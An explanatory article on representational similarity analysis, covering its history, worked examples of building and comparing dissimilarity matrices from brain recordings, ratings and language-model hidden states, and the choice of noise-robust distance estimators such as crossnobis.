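# Comparing representations that have different units: representational similarity analysis across brains, behaviour and language models

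## Why units cannot be matched and relations can

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems represent the same things when the measurements of one have no counterpart in those of the other. The systems may be two brains, a brain and a computer model, or a language model and a group of people answering a questionnaire. A researcher presents the same items (words, pictures, sentences) to both systems and calculates, within each system, how much the responses to every pair of items differ. The researcher then checks whether the pairs that differ most in one system also differ most in the other.

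The name comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method as a way to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. It had been cited more than 3,300 times, according to *The topology of representational geometry* (2025). Psychologists had the underlying idea by 1970, and in the 1990s two researchers in San Diego developed nearly the same procedure while answering a philosophical objection about whether two minds can share a thought.

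### The item-by-unit table

Very different kinds of data fit the same table layout, with a row for each item and a column for each unit. A unit is one measured dimension of the system, and an item's response pattern is its row of values. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) uses this layout for all the data its software accepts, whether the columns hold voxels, sensors, neurons or model features.

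In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a column is a voxel, a small block of brain tissue often about two millimetres on a side and containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The entry is an estimate of how strongly the blood-oxygen signal in that block changed after the person saw the item. In electroencephalography (EEG), a column is an electrode on the scalp and the entry is a voltage at a chosen moment. Each electrode records a mixture of activity from much of the brain, so neighbouring columns are often nearly identical. When researchers record from single neurons with fine wires, the entry is a firing rate in spikes per second. In a rating study, a column is a question, such as how alive a thing is, and the entry is the average score people gave. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for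 each token at each layer. A column is one position in that list. Nobody assigned the position a meaning, and its values have no physical unit.

The number of columns depends on the equipment and the researcher's choices. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared monkey and human responses to the same 92 pictures, which formed the rows of both tables. The monkey table had 674 columns, one per neuron, and the human table had 316, one per voxel. A rating study may have two columns or sixty, and a table of a language model's hidden states usually has hundreds or thousands.

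Having the same number of units would not help much. If a cap has 64 electrodes and a questionnaire has 64 questions, there is still no reason to pair electrode 17 with question 17. Even columns of data from a single session can be hard to compare directly. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that in combined electric and magnetic recordings, response sizes vary by orders of magnitude between sensor types. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025), which combined fMRI, EEG and the layers of an artificial network, uses the phrase "incommensurate measurement spaces" for this problem.

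Suppose we present four words to a person in a scanner and measure the response to each word in three voxels, while a group of raters scores the same words on two scales.

| Item | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Alive | Graspable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| hammer | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| saw | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Pairing the columns by eye leaves one voxel unmatched. Voxel 2 roughly matches the graspable scale, since both are higher for the tools, but voxels 1 and 3 are both higher for the animals and only one rating remains. With only four items, columns can also look alike by chance. A more flexible approach is to fit a formula that predicts each column of one table from a weighted mixture of the other table's columns. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that such mappings can be difficult to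 establish and generally require a separate set of experimental data.

### Why two brains have no common list of neurons

Units cannot be fully matched even between two members of one species measured with the same instrument, neuron by neuron. Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that a complete one-to-one pairing needs equal numbers of neurons, and different individuals have different numbers. No such pairing therefore exists between two people or two monkeys, let alone between a person and a monkey.

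The argument is valid but narrow. It excludes only a pairing that uses every neuron exactly once. Most neurons in one brain could still have a close counterpart in another, with some left over, and the argument does not apply to weighted mixtures. The paper also gives a wider reason, which is that nature and nurture make every primate brain unique, so any spatial alignment of two brains must fail at some level of detail. Alignment does work at a coarse level, and earlier imaging studies had already matched whole regions of monkey and human visual cortex. The paper compares brain regions to fingers, whose ridges differ from person to person although the same finger is recognisable in everyone and does the same job. A brain region may likewise serve the same function in two individuals while its fine-grained activity is unique to each.

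The fine-grained activity therefore has to be compared without an alignment between individuals. Representational similarity analysis does this by comparing each response pattern only with other patterns from the same individual. The results go into a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table whose rows and columns are labelled by the items. Each entry gives the dissimilarity between the response patterns of two items. The diagonal usually holds zeros, since an item does not differ from itself, and the two halves mirror each other. An RDM for *n* items therefore has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate entries, which is six for four items and 4,186 for 92.

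This table no longer contains the units. A system with three voxels and a system with two ratings both yield a four-by-four RDM for the four words above, and the cell for dog and hammer is in the same place in both. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". They also describe it spatially, with each unit as an axis of a space and each item as a point whose coordinates are its response pattern. The RDM lists the distances between the points, and these distances describe the points' arrangement, which is the system's representational geometry. Two spaces can have different axes, and different numbers of them, and still contain points in the same arrangement.

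### Where the relational answer came from

Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, the psychologists who gave this idea its modern form in 1970, wanted to explain how something in the head can represent a shape in the world, not to compare brains. The traditional answer was that the representation resembles the shape, so the representation of a square is itself in some way square. That explains little, because something in the head would still have to recognise the inner square. *Renewing the respect for similarity* (2012) also argues that resemblance between an object and its representation only postpones the problem.

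Shepard and Chipman proposed comparing the relations among representations with the relations among the objects they represent. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. This likeness between two sets of relations is a second-order isomorphism, whereas a first-order isomorphism would be a likeness between an object and its own representation. To test the idea, they asked people to judge how similar in shape 15 US states were, pair by pair, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgments agreed closely, so the experimenters could infer something about the structure of imagined shapes without any access to what an imagined state is like in the head. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* quotes Shepard's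 later statement of the principle, that the relations among objects as imagined must to some degree mirror those among the same objects as perceived.

This claim left open how a visual system could produce such a correspondence. Edelman (1998) proposed a mechanism in *Representation is representation of similarities*. The visual system would contain a small number of modules, each tuned to one reference shape. A module responds most strongly to its own shape and more weakly the more a stimulus differs from it. A new shape therefore produces one response per module. Together, these responses describe its similarity to the reference shapes and place it in a space with one dimension per module, so no module has to reconstruct the shape's geometry. If the modules are tuned to a cat, a fish and a car, a fox produces a strong response in the cat module and a weak one in the car module. A wolf produces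 similar responses, so it lies near the fox in this space.

Edelman also distinguished grades of faithfulness. At a minimum, a representation must map different objects to different points. That is enough to tell objects apart, but it gives no basis for treating a new object like a familiar one. A better representation preserves nearest neighbours, so an object more similar to a wolf than to a car is also closer to the wolf in the representation. The most faithful grade preserves the rank order of all the distances. With enough points, that order alone nearly determines the whole arrangement, apart from its size, position and orientation.

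Edelman's second-order isomorphism, like Shepard and Chipman's, holds between a mind and the world. RSA compares two systems with each other instead, which supports a weaker conclusion. Two systems that preserve the true similarities among objects must agree, but they may also agree because they distort those similarities in the same way. Edelman took a step towards RSA in a separate study the same year, in which he and colleagues analysed the similarities among fMRI patterns evoked by pictures of animals and vehicles. Kriegeskorte and colleagues credit him as a pioneer for this work.

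The problem of comparing two systems arose most sharply in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that two concepts are similar in meaning if they occupy nearby positions in a neural network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that this works only within one space. To say that one person's concept of a dog resembles another's, one must first say that both people have the same space, which requires their dimensions to be the same. But asking whether a dimension in one head means the same as a dimension in another raises the original question about sameness of meaning again. They concluded that Churchland's view made the content of each thought depend on all of a person's other thoughts, with no way to tell whether two people's systems of thoughts matched. Communication and language learning would then be impossible.

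Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, agreed that on Churchland's view a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, but they argued that it is possible to find out whether two spaces contain the same relations. If proximity is what carries content, they reasoned, neither the identity nor the number of the dimensions matters. One needs only to know whether the points in one space have the same relative distances as the points in the other.

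Researchers already compared networks informally by grouping each network's activations into a tree by proximity and comparing the trees by eye, but this gave no numerical measure of similarity. Laakso and Cottrell instead calculated the Euclidean distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network, then correlated the two lists of distances. This is essentially RSA, although they did not call it that. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space does not change the distances within it, and correlation also ignores differences in overall scale.

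They tried it on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In one experiment the networks had three hidden units each (units between input and output) and received the light measurements in one of four codes, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. Networks with the same code but different random starting weights agreed with correlations above 0.87. Between networks with different codes, the correlations were above 0.8 for three of the codes and somewhat lower with the fourth. The fourth code matters more because the other three were already alike before any learning. Two of them correlated at nearly 1 with each other, and the third at about 0.6 with both. The fourth code, which numbered the samples in order, was almost unrelated to the rest.

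A further experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934. Their correlation with the raw input was only 0.232, so the shared structure was not a copy of the input. Three units cannot be paired one-to-one with ten, yet the distances agreed closely. Between networks with different input codes, however, the correlation was only about 0.3, which the paper attributes to shorter training. The evidence for similarity across network sizes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for similarity across input codes.

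This partly answers Fodor and Lepore. It refutes the claim that nobody could compare two spaces without first identifying their dimensions. But it replaces sameness of content with degrees of similarity, and gives no score at which two networks count as thinking the same thing. A longer treatment by the same two authors in 2000 accordingly refers to sameness, or at least similarity, of content across differences in weights and architecture. The method also depends on labelling each point with the stimulus that caused it. Without labels, a space of colours and a space of musical keys could contain the same set of distances and yet be unrelated. The labels rule out such cases, but they come from outside the networks, so the relations among the points do not determine content by themselves.

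Ten years later, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini faced a practical problem. Neuroscience had brain measurements, behavioural measurements and computational models, but few ways to compare them quantitatively. To check a network model against a scan, a researcher had to say which model unit corresponded to which voxel. Similar difficulties arose in comparing fMRI with scalp recordings, one subject with another, and one species with another. RDMs dealt with all of these difficulties because they can be computed from any source of response patterns. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini demonstrated the method on fMRI responses to pictures of objects. They computed one RDM from early visual cortex and another from the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, and compared both with models that ranged from simple to complex. They also added statistical tests, which the earlier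 philosophical work had not needed.

### The four words worked through

The table of voxels and ratings is small enough to analyse by hand. As the measure of dissimilarity, take the squared Euclidean distance: subtract one item's value from the other's in each column, square the differences and add them up. For dog and hammer the three voxels give (2 − 0)² + (0 − 3)² + (1 − 0)² = 4 + 9 + 1 = 14. The two ratings give (9 − 1)² + (2 − 9)² = 64 + 49 = 113. The voxel RDM as a whole looks like this:

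| | dog | cat | hammer | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| hammer | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| saw | 18 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

The six entries above the diagonal contain everything in it. Listed beside the six from the ratings, with their ranks from smallest to largest, they are:

| Pair | Voxel distance | Rank | Rating distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
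| dog–hammer | 14 | 5 | 113 | 6 |
| dog–saw | 18 | 6 | 100 | 5 |
| cat–hammer | 9 | 3 | 74 | 4 |
| cat–saw | 11 | 4 | 65 | 3 |
| hammer–saw | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing 14 with 113 is meaningless because one number comes from a blood-oxygen signal and the other from a nine-point scale. But their ranks can be compared using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6*S*/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *m* is the number of pairs and *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here each pair's two ranks differ by one, so *S* is 6, *m* is 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

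The agreement comes from the split between animals and tools. In both tables, the two animals are close together, the two tools are close together, and the animals are far from the tools. The tables differ in finer details, such as which pair is closest, which is dog and cat in the voxel data but hammer and saw in the raters' judgments.

If the voxels are reordered so that voxel 3 comes first, then voxel 1, then voxel 2, the pattern for dog becomes (1, 2, 0) and the pattern for hammer becomes (0, 0, 3). Their squared distance is still 14, because 1 + 4 + 9 has the same three terms in a different order. The distances for the other five pairs don't change either, so the RDM and the score of 0.83 stay the same, and a researcher can compute both without knowing which voxel each column represents.

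Each column in a table does have to refer to the same unit for every item. Swapping voxels 1 and 2 for hammer only would change its pattern to (3, 0, 0) and reduce its distance from dog from 14 to 2. This is seldom a problem in practice, because a voxel or hidden-state coordinate keeps its place across items within the same system.

Each row must still represent the same item in both systems. Swapping the labels of cat and hammer in the rating table would preserve its distances but put them in the wrong cells, and the correlation with the voxels would drop from 0.83 to −0.31. The correlation cannot be relied on to reveal such a mistake, however. Swapping hammer and saw instead raises the correlation to 0.94, so the labels have to come from the record of what each system received.

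Deciding what counts as the same item can take judgment. A person in a scanner who sees a photograph of a saw has seen a tool, but a language model given only the word "saw" may process it partly as the past tense of "see". *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026) treated a photograph of a scene and its one-sentence caption as one item in two forms. The study used these pairs to line up people's similarity judgments of the captions with their judgments of the photographs, and the two sets of judgments closely matched.

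## From voxels, electrodes and neurons to dissimilarities

The voxel table for dog, cat, hammer and saw had one noise-free number for each voxel and word. A scanner records a long, noisy series of measurements in each voxel while the participant is presented with one item after another, and researchers estimate the response to each item from that series. They then choose a dissimilarity estimator, the formula that turns two response patterns into one entry of the RDM. Noise makes items look further apart than they are, and under some conditions also changes which pairs look closest.

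### One response pattern per item

In fMRI, the blood-oxygen signal rises and falls over many seconds after an item appears, so the responses to successive items overlap. Researchers separate them with a regression called the general linear model. They use the times when each item was on the screen to predict the time course it should produce in a responsive voxel. These predictions form columns of a matrix *X*, which also has columns for nuisances such as head movement. If *Y* holds the measured signal, with one column per voxel, the best-fitting weights are *B* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*. The weight for dog in voxel 1 estimates how strongly that voxel responded to the dog, and the weights for dog across all voxels are its response pattern. The residuals, which are the part of the signal that the regression cannot explain, provide a sample of the noise.

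A scanning session is divided into runs, and researchers usually estimate a new set of patterns from each. *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization on the reliability of neural dissimilarity* (Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed three experiments in which each person completed 6 to 16 runs of three to eight minutes. Researchers can later use the independent estimates of the same pattern to correct for noise. Some newer methods estimate a weight for every presentation of an item. These estimates can be more accurate, but those from the same run are correlated, so it is usually better to average them within the run first.

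EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with sensors around the head, track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. After filtering the recording and removing artefacts such as eye blinks, researchers cut it into epochs, stretches of time aligned to the moment an item appeared, and average the epochs for each item. The response pattern at any time point is the set of averaged values, one per sensor. Each time point therefore has its own RDM, and the sequence of RDMs shows how the geometry changes as the brain processes the item. *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG* (Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy, 2018) analysed data from 306 sensors, from 100 milliseconds before each picture appeared to 1,000 milliseconds after, in steps of 10 milliseconds.

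For single neurons, the simplest method is to count each neuron's spikes in a fixed window after the item appears. Moving the window through time gives a series of RDMs, as with EEG. With other kinds of recording, researchers often subtract the activity measured before the item appears, but with spikes this can produce negative rates, which formulas designed for counts cannot handle. Subtracting a baseline for each presentation can still be useful in a brain area whose average firing rate drifts strongly and slowly, because it can reduce the drift.

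### Euclidean and correlation distance

Let *a* and *b* be the response patterns of two items, with *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ their values in unit *k*. The squared Euclidean distance, used for the four words, is

*d*² = Σₖ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)²

and the Euclidean distance is its square root. Many researchers prefer the squared form because it adds up across independent dimensions. If two items differ by 2 in one such dimension and by 3 in another, their total squared distance is 4 + 9 = 13.

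The classic alternative in RSA is the correlation distance, 1 − *r*, where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the two patterns across units:

*r* = Σₖ (*a*ₖ − *ā*)(*b*ₖ − *b̄*) / √[Σₖ (*a*ₖ − *ā*)² · Σₖ (*b*ₖ − *b̄*)²]

Here *ā* and *b̄* are the averages of each pattern over its units. The result ranges from 0 for patterns of the same shape to 2 for opposite ones. Subtracting the averages removes differences in overall activity, and dividing by the denominator removes differences in how strongly each pattern varies around its average.

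The two formulas can rank the same pairs differently. In the four-word example, the squared Euclidean distance was 1 between dog and cat and 2 between hammer and saw. The correlation distances are 0.13 and 0.03, so the tools are now the closest pair. Saw had a stronger overall response than hammer, but this difference doesn't affect the correlation distance. The order of all six voxel distances now matches the raters' order, which raises the Spearman correlation between the two tables from 0.83 to 1. The measured agreement between two systems therefore depends partly on the choice of dissimilarity formula.

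In fMRI, it makes sense to remove the average because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, which exaggerates what they have in common relative to the finer differences among them. Scaling the patterns to equal strength is harder to justify. Suppose two items evoke no response in a region, so their measured patterns are pure noise, such as (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The patterns are unrelated, so *r* is 0 and the correlation distance is 1. Two other items evoke strong, similar responses, (5, 1, 5, 1) and (5, 1, 4, 2), and their correlation distance is only 0.05. The region seems to distinguish the first pair far better than the second, although it did not respond to either item in the first pair. The squared Euclidean distances are 0.08 for the first pair and 2 for the second, which reverses the order. Subtracting each pattern's average without rescaling it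 avoids the problem, but also discards any real differences in overall activity.

The correlation distance is also sensitive to responses that all items share. Any picture evokes some activity simply by appearing on a screen. Adding this common pattern to every item leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but makes all the patterns more correlated. Guggenmos and colleagues found that correlation distances in MEG fell after a picture appeared, at the same time as classifiers became able to tell the pictures apart. Subtracting the average pattern across all items removed most of the shared response but also made the remaining patterns negatively correlated, even before any picture had appeared.

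### Correcting for unequal and correlated noise

Both formulas treat all units alike, which causes problems when units have different scales, as different types of EEG and MEG sensor do. If one sensor's values are 1,000 times larger than another's, the same relative change adds a million times more to the squared distance. Units also differ in how noisy they are, and an fMRI voxel next to a large blood vessel, for example, may fluctuate widely whatever the person sees.

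The simplest correction divides each unit's values by the standard deviation of its noise, which removes the units of measurement and reduces the influence of noisy units. It does not correct for noise that several units share. Neighbouring voxels tend to drift together, so if both respond more strongly to one item than to another, the difference could easily be drift, whereas a difference in which one voxel's response rises and the other's falls is much less likely to arise by chance.

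The squared Mahalanobis distance takes both problems into account:

*d*² = (*a* − *b*) Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *b*)ᵀ

In this formula, Σ is the noise covariance matrix, not a sum. It has a row and a column for each unit, with each unit's noise variance on the diagonal and the noise covariances between units elsewhere. Multiplying by its inverse is the matrix version of dividing by the noise variance. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) also divides the result by the number of voxels, so that researchers can compare regions of different sizes.

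Suppose the noise in two voxels has variance 1 and correlation 0.8. One pair of items differs by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). Both squared Euclidean distances are 2, but the squared Mahalanobis distances are (1 + 1 − 1.6)/0.36 ≈ 1.1 for the first pair and (1 + 1 + 1.6)/0.36 = 10 for the second. The second difference is much easier to detect because it is perpendicular to the direction of the shared noise.

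Researchers can also multiply each pattern by Σ^(−1/2) and then calculate ordinary Euclidean distances. The multiplication, called whitening or multivariate noise normalisation, gives every unit a noise variance of 1 and removes the noise correlations between units.

In fMRI, researchers estimate Σ from the residuals of the regression. The estimated matrix has no inverse when a region has more voxels than the run has scans, so researchers shrink it by pulling the covariances between voxels partway towards zero. For MEG, Guggenmos and colleagues obtained less reliable RDMs when they estimated Σ only from the period before the picture appeared than when they used the whole epoch, probably because the noise changes once the brain responds. They calculated Σ separately for each picture and then averaged the estimates, so that real differences between pictures did not count as noise.

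Whitening can also distort the geometry. According to teaching slides by Martin Hebart, also titled *Representational similarity analysis*, this happens when the features that the brain represents are really correlated, whereas whitening recovers the original geometry when the measurement itself introduced the unequal scales or correlations.

Spike counts need a different treatment because their noise grows with the response. In the standard Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean, so a neuron that averages 20 spikes varies more from trial to trial than one that averages 2. One solution is to take the square root of every rate, which makes the noise roughly equal at all levels, and then use Euclidean distance. Another is a distance derived from the Poisson model:

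*d* = Σₖ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)(log *a*ₖ − log *b*ₖ)

where Σₖ is again a sum over units. This is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well a single response reveals which of two items caused it. A rise from 2 spikes to 4 gives 2 × log 2 = 1.39, while a rise from 20 to 22 gives 2 × log 1.1 = 0.19. The squared Euclidean distance is 4 in both cases. The same divergence calculated for Gaussian noise with equal covariance is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so both formulas measure how easily a reader of the responses could tell two items apart.

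### Why noise pushes items apart

Whitening does not remove a further problem, which is that noise inflates distances on average. Let *a* and *b* now be the true patterns, and let the measured patterns be *a* + *e* and *b* + *f*, where *e* and *f* are noise that averages to zero. The measured squared distance is

|*a* − *b* + *e* − *f*|² = |*a* − *b*|² + 2(*a* − *b*)·(*e* − *f*) + |*e* − *f*|²

The first term on the right is the true squared distance. The second averages to zero. The third is a square, so it cannot average to zero when there is noise. If the noise is independent between the items and has variance σ² in each of *P* units, the third term averages 2*P*σ². With 100 voxels and a noise variance of 1, two items with identical true patterns will have an average squared distance of 200.

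The remedy is to measure the difference between two items twice, in independent runs, and multiply the two differences instead of squaring one. In a single voxel, suppose the true difference is 2 and the noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability in each run. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| Difference in run 1 | Difference in run 2 | Squared average of the runs | Product of the runs |
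|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mean** | | **4.5** | **4** |

The true squared difference is 4. With a single run, the bias would be 1. Averaging the runs before squaring reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. The product is correct on average because noise that is positive in one run is equally likely to be positive or negative in the other.

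If the true difference is 0, the measured differences are 1 or −1, and the four products are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Their mean is 0, which is correct. Replacing the negative products with zeros would raise the mean to 0.5, and deleting them would raise it to 1, so researchers must keep negative estimates even though a distance cannot be negative. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* uses "dissimilarity" instead of "distance" partly to include estimators of this kind. Some ways of drawing the geometry as a map require non-negative distances, so an exception is unavoidable there.

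With many voxels, the method multiplies the differences from the two runs voxel by voxel and adds up the products. Walther (2014), in *Estimating representational dissimilarity measures*, gives an example with two voxels. In the first run, item A has the pattern (0.8, 0.5) and item B (0.3, 0.6), a difference of (0.5, −0.1). In the second run, the patterns are (0.7, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4), a difference of (0.2, 0.2). The cross-validated estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 + (−0.1) × 0.2 = 0.08. Averaging the runs first and then squaring gives 0.125. The cross-validated estimate is right on average, but any single estimate may be too high or too low, so these numbers alone don't show which result is closer to the truth.

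Combining this method with the noise covariance gives the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or crossnobis. For *R* runs it is

*d* = 1/(*R*(*R* − 1)) · Σ over all *i* ≠ *j* of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) Σ⁻¹ (*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)ᵀ

where *a*ᵢ is the pattern of item *a* in run *i*. Four runs provide six different pairs to average. An average of zero now means that the region's patterns do not distinguish the two items, so researchers can test whether a dissimilarity is above zero. They can also ask whether one pair is twice as far apart as another, which makes no sense when an unknown amount of noise has inflated both distances.

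The literature uses the name "cross-validated Mahalanobis distance" for more than one measure. Ritchie and colleagues point out that crossnobis takes Σ from the regression residuals, whereas other studies calculate it from how an item's weights vary between runs and give the result the same name. The two methods produce different matrices and therefore different distances.

### When the bias changes the order of distances

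If every item has the same amount of independent noise, the bias adds 2*P*σ² to every squared distance, so the expected squared distances are in the correct order even without cross-validation. Much of RSA uses only this order, so the bias then has little effect. Random error can still reverse the order of two nearly equal distances, with or without cross-validation.

Unequal noise is more serious because it can reverse the order of the distances. Suppose item B appeared less often than items A and C, so its noise variance, summed over all voxels, is 5, while theirs is 1. The true squared distance is 4 between A and B and 6 between A and C. The expected measured values are 4 + 1 + 5 = 10 and 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, so A wrongly appears closer to C than to B.

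Noise that two items share has the opposite effect. Items that often appear close together in a run may share a slow drift in the signal, which raises or lowers both patterns together and so partly cancels in the difference between them. Suppose each item's total noise variance is 3. The squared distance is then biased upward by 6 for a pair with independent noise, but by only 3 for a pair whose noise correlates at 0.5. If the true squared distance is 2 for the correlated pair and 1 for the other, their expected measurements are 5 and 7, so the pairs are again ranked in the wrong order.

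Cross-validation corrects both cases, because it multiplies differences from one run only by differences from another. It requires the noise to be independent between runs. If one item always comes right after another, any resulting distortion will recur in every run, and cross-validation will not separate it from the response.

### Tests of reliability

The argument for cross-validation is mathematical, but it takes experiments to find out which estimator gives the most repeatable RDMs. Walther and colleagues tested this for fMRI in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016), using simulations and four real datasets. They split each person's data in half, calculated an RDM from each half, and measured how well the two agreed. They compared the correlation distance, the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, and the accuracy of a linear classifier, a program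 that learns to distinguish two items using some of their patterns and is then tested on the rest. Many earlier studies had used classification accuracy as a measure of dissimilarity, since items that are easy to tell apart must have different patterns.

All the continuous distances were substantially more reliable than classification accuracy. Walther and colleagues give two reasons. A classifier's answers are either right or wrong, so with eight test patterns its accuracy can take only nine values, and two pairs of conditions at quite different distances may both score 100%. A classifier's learned boundary also stops working well if all the patterns shift together between runs, but such a shift doesn't change the differences between patterns. Multivariate noise normalisation made every measure more reliable. Walther and colleagues concluded that the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance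 was preferable to both classification accuracy and the correlation distance.

Guggenmos and colleagues ran a comparable test on MEG recordings from 16 people who had viewed the same 92 pictures in two sessions. Comparing sessions is stricter than splitting one session in half, because a person's alertness and the noise in individual sensors can change between visits. Noise normalisation raised the correlation between the two sessions' RDMs by 0.07 on average, and usually mattered more than the choice of distance. Much of the gain came from scaling down the noisy sensors, though correcting for correlations between sensors helped further. Cross-validating the Euclidean distance reduced its reliability by 0.005, which was not statistically significant. Ordinary Euclidean distances stayed high long after a picture had appeared, while cross-validated ones declined after about 100 milliseconds,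 in line with the classifiers' accuracy.

Without cross-validation, the correlation distance was more reliable than the Euclidean distance, by 0.057. The advantage disappeared when Guggenmos and colleagues subtracted the average response to all pictures, so it seems to have come from activity shared across pictures. Reliability alone is therefore not enough to judge a distance measure, because consistent but irrelevant activity can also produce the same RDM twice. Cross-validation reduced the reliability of the correlation distance by 0.059, because its denominator can then become very small or even negative. Guggenmos and colleagues recommend the cross-validated Euclidean distance on normalised data, which is essentially crossnobis.

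The evidence for noise normalisation in fMRI is less consistent. Ritchie and colleagues tested it on people viewing striped patterns, photographs of objects, and videos of people touching each other or objects. They examined reliability within and between people, across several brain regions, four dissimilarity measures and different amounts of spatial smoothing. The effect varied widely, and the largest gains were for the cross-validated Euclidean distance in the first two experiments. They also cite a 2018 study by Charest, Kriegeskorte and Kay, in which normalisation made RDMs less reliable unless the researchers combined it with a separate method for removing noise from the regression. They advise being conservative about adding processing steps. These results suggest that the benefit of whitening depends on the dataset, and perhaps on how well researchers can estimate a very large covariance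 matrix from a limited number of scans. They do not weaken the case for cross-validation, which does not depend on Σ.

### Choosing an estimator

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends crossnobis for fMRI in most cases. The developers of rsatoolbox, the Python software for RSA, also advise whitening fMRI patterns, at least by dividing each voxel's response by its own noise level. For EEG and MEG, they say the noise covariance can be critical and recommend either shrinking its estimate or correcting each sensor separately. For spikes, they offer the Poisson distance, with and without cross-validation, and consider it optional to account for correlations between neurons because these are usually weaker than correlations between voxels or sensors.

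The choice between ordinary and cross-validated distances depends on the experiment. If the noise is equal and independent across items, ordinary Mahalanobis distances give the right expected order and vary slightly less from one sample to the next. Crossnobis, the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, is better when a model makes predictions about the zero point, for instance that a region does not distinguish two items at all. If the noise is unequal or correlated between items, only cross-validated distances are safe, and they require repeated, independent measurements of every item. Without those measurements, a researcher with uneven noise cannot recover even the order of the distances, and the developers advise using a different experimental design.

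## From ratings, word associations and hidden states to dissimilarities

In a behavioural experiment, people can judge directly how much two items differ, which gives an RDM without any response patterns. An experiment can also produce response patterns, for example when raters score every item on a list of scales and the researcher calculates the distances between items. Language models provide response patterns with almost no measurement noise, since the same text gives the same hidden states each time. However, each word has many hidden states, so the researcher has to choose among them.

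### Rating pairs and arranging items

The simplest way to get dissimilarities is to ask people to rate how similar every pair of items is. In *Predicting patient‐reported quality of vision through multifocal optics*, participants saw 15 hand-drawn images of how a point of light spreads when viewed through a lens. They rated the similarity of every pair, including each image with itself, from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings and converted them to dissimilarities. One way to do this is to subtract each average from 10. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 105 for 15 items to 17,955 for 190, not counting pairs of an item with itself. The method also assumes that people use the scale the same way throughout a session.

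Participants also need to know what kind of similarity to judge. In *Sensorimotor distance*, Wingfield and Connell (2022) repeat the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that any two things share infinitely many properties. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 100 kg, less than 101 kg, and so on. Two things are therefore similar only in some respect, and if the instructions don't name one, each participant has to choose one.

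Arranging items on a screen takes much less time. In *Inverse MDS*, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) had participants drag icons so that similar items ended up close together. A single arrangement of 20 items gives 190 distances. The method is called inverse because multidimensional scaling (MDS) draws a map from a table of distances, while this method recovers the table from participants' maps.

Distances on a flat screen cannot represent every set of dissimilarities. Three items can all be the same distance apart, but four cannot. If a participant puts four equally dissimilar items in a square, the diagonals are 1.41 times as long as the sides. The method therefore combines several arrangements. *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement* explains that the first trial shows the whole set, and an algorithm then selects subsets that will provide the most evidence about the least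 certain dissimilarities. The participant can place any three of the four items at equal distances, so the combined trials can reveal a structure that no single screen could show. People may spread a small subset over the same area as a large one, so researchers must rescale the arrangements before averaging them. They also have to assume that people apply the same standard each time, although someone arranging only dogs may attend to details that hardly mattered when hammers were also on the screen.

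### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one least like the others, which marks the remaining two as the most similar pair. This avoids rating scales altogether. The simplest way to build an RDM from the choices is to count them:

dissimilarity = 1 − (times the pair was chosen as most similar) / (times the pair appeared together)

The words dog, cat, hammer and saw form four triplets. If people always separate animals from tools, they will match dog with cat in the two triplets that contain both animals, and hammer with saw in the other two. Those two pairs get a dissimilarity of 0 and the other four pairs get 1, so the finer differences in the earlier ratings disappear. With *n* items, each pair can appear with *n* − 2 different third items, so larger sets allow finer gradations.

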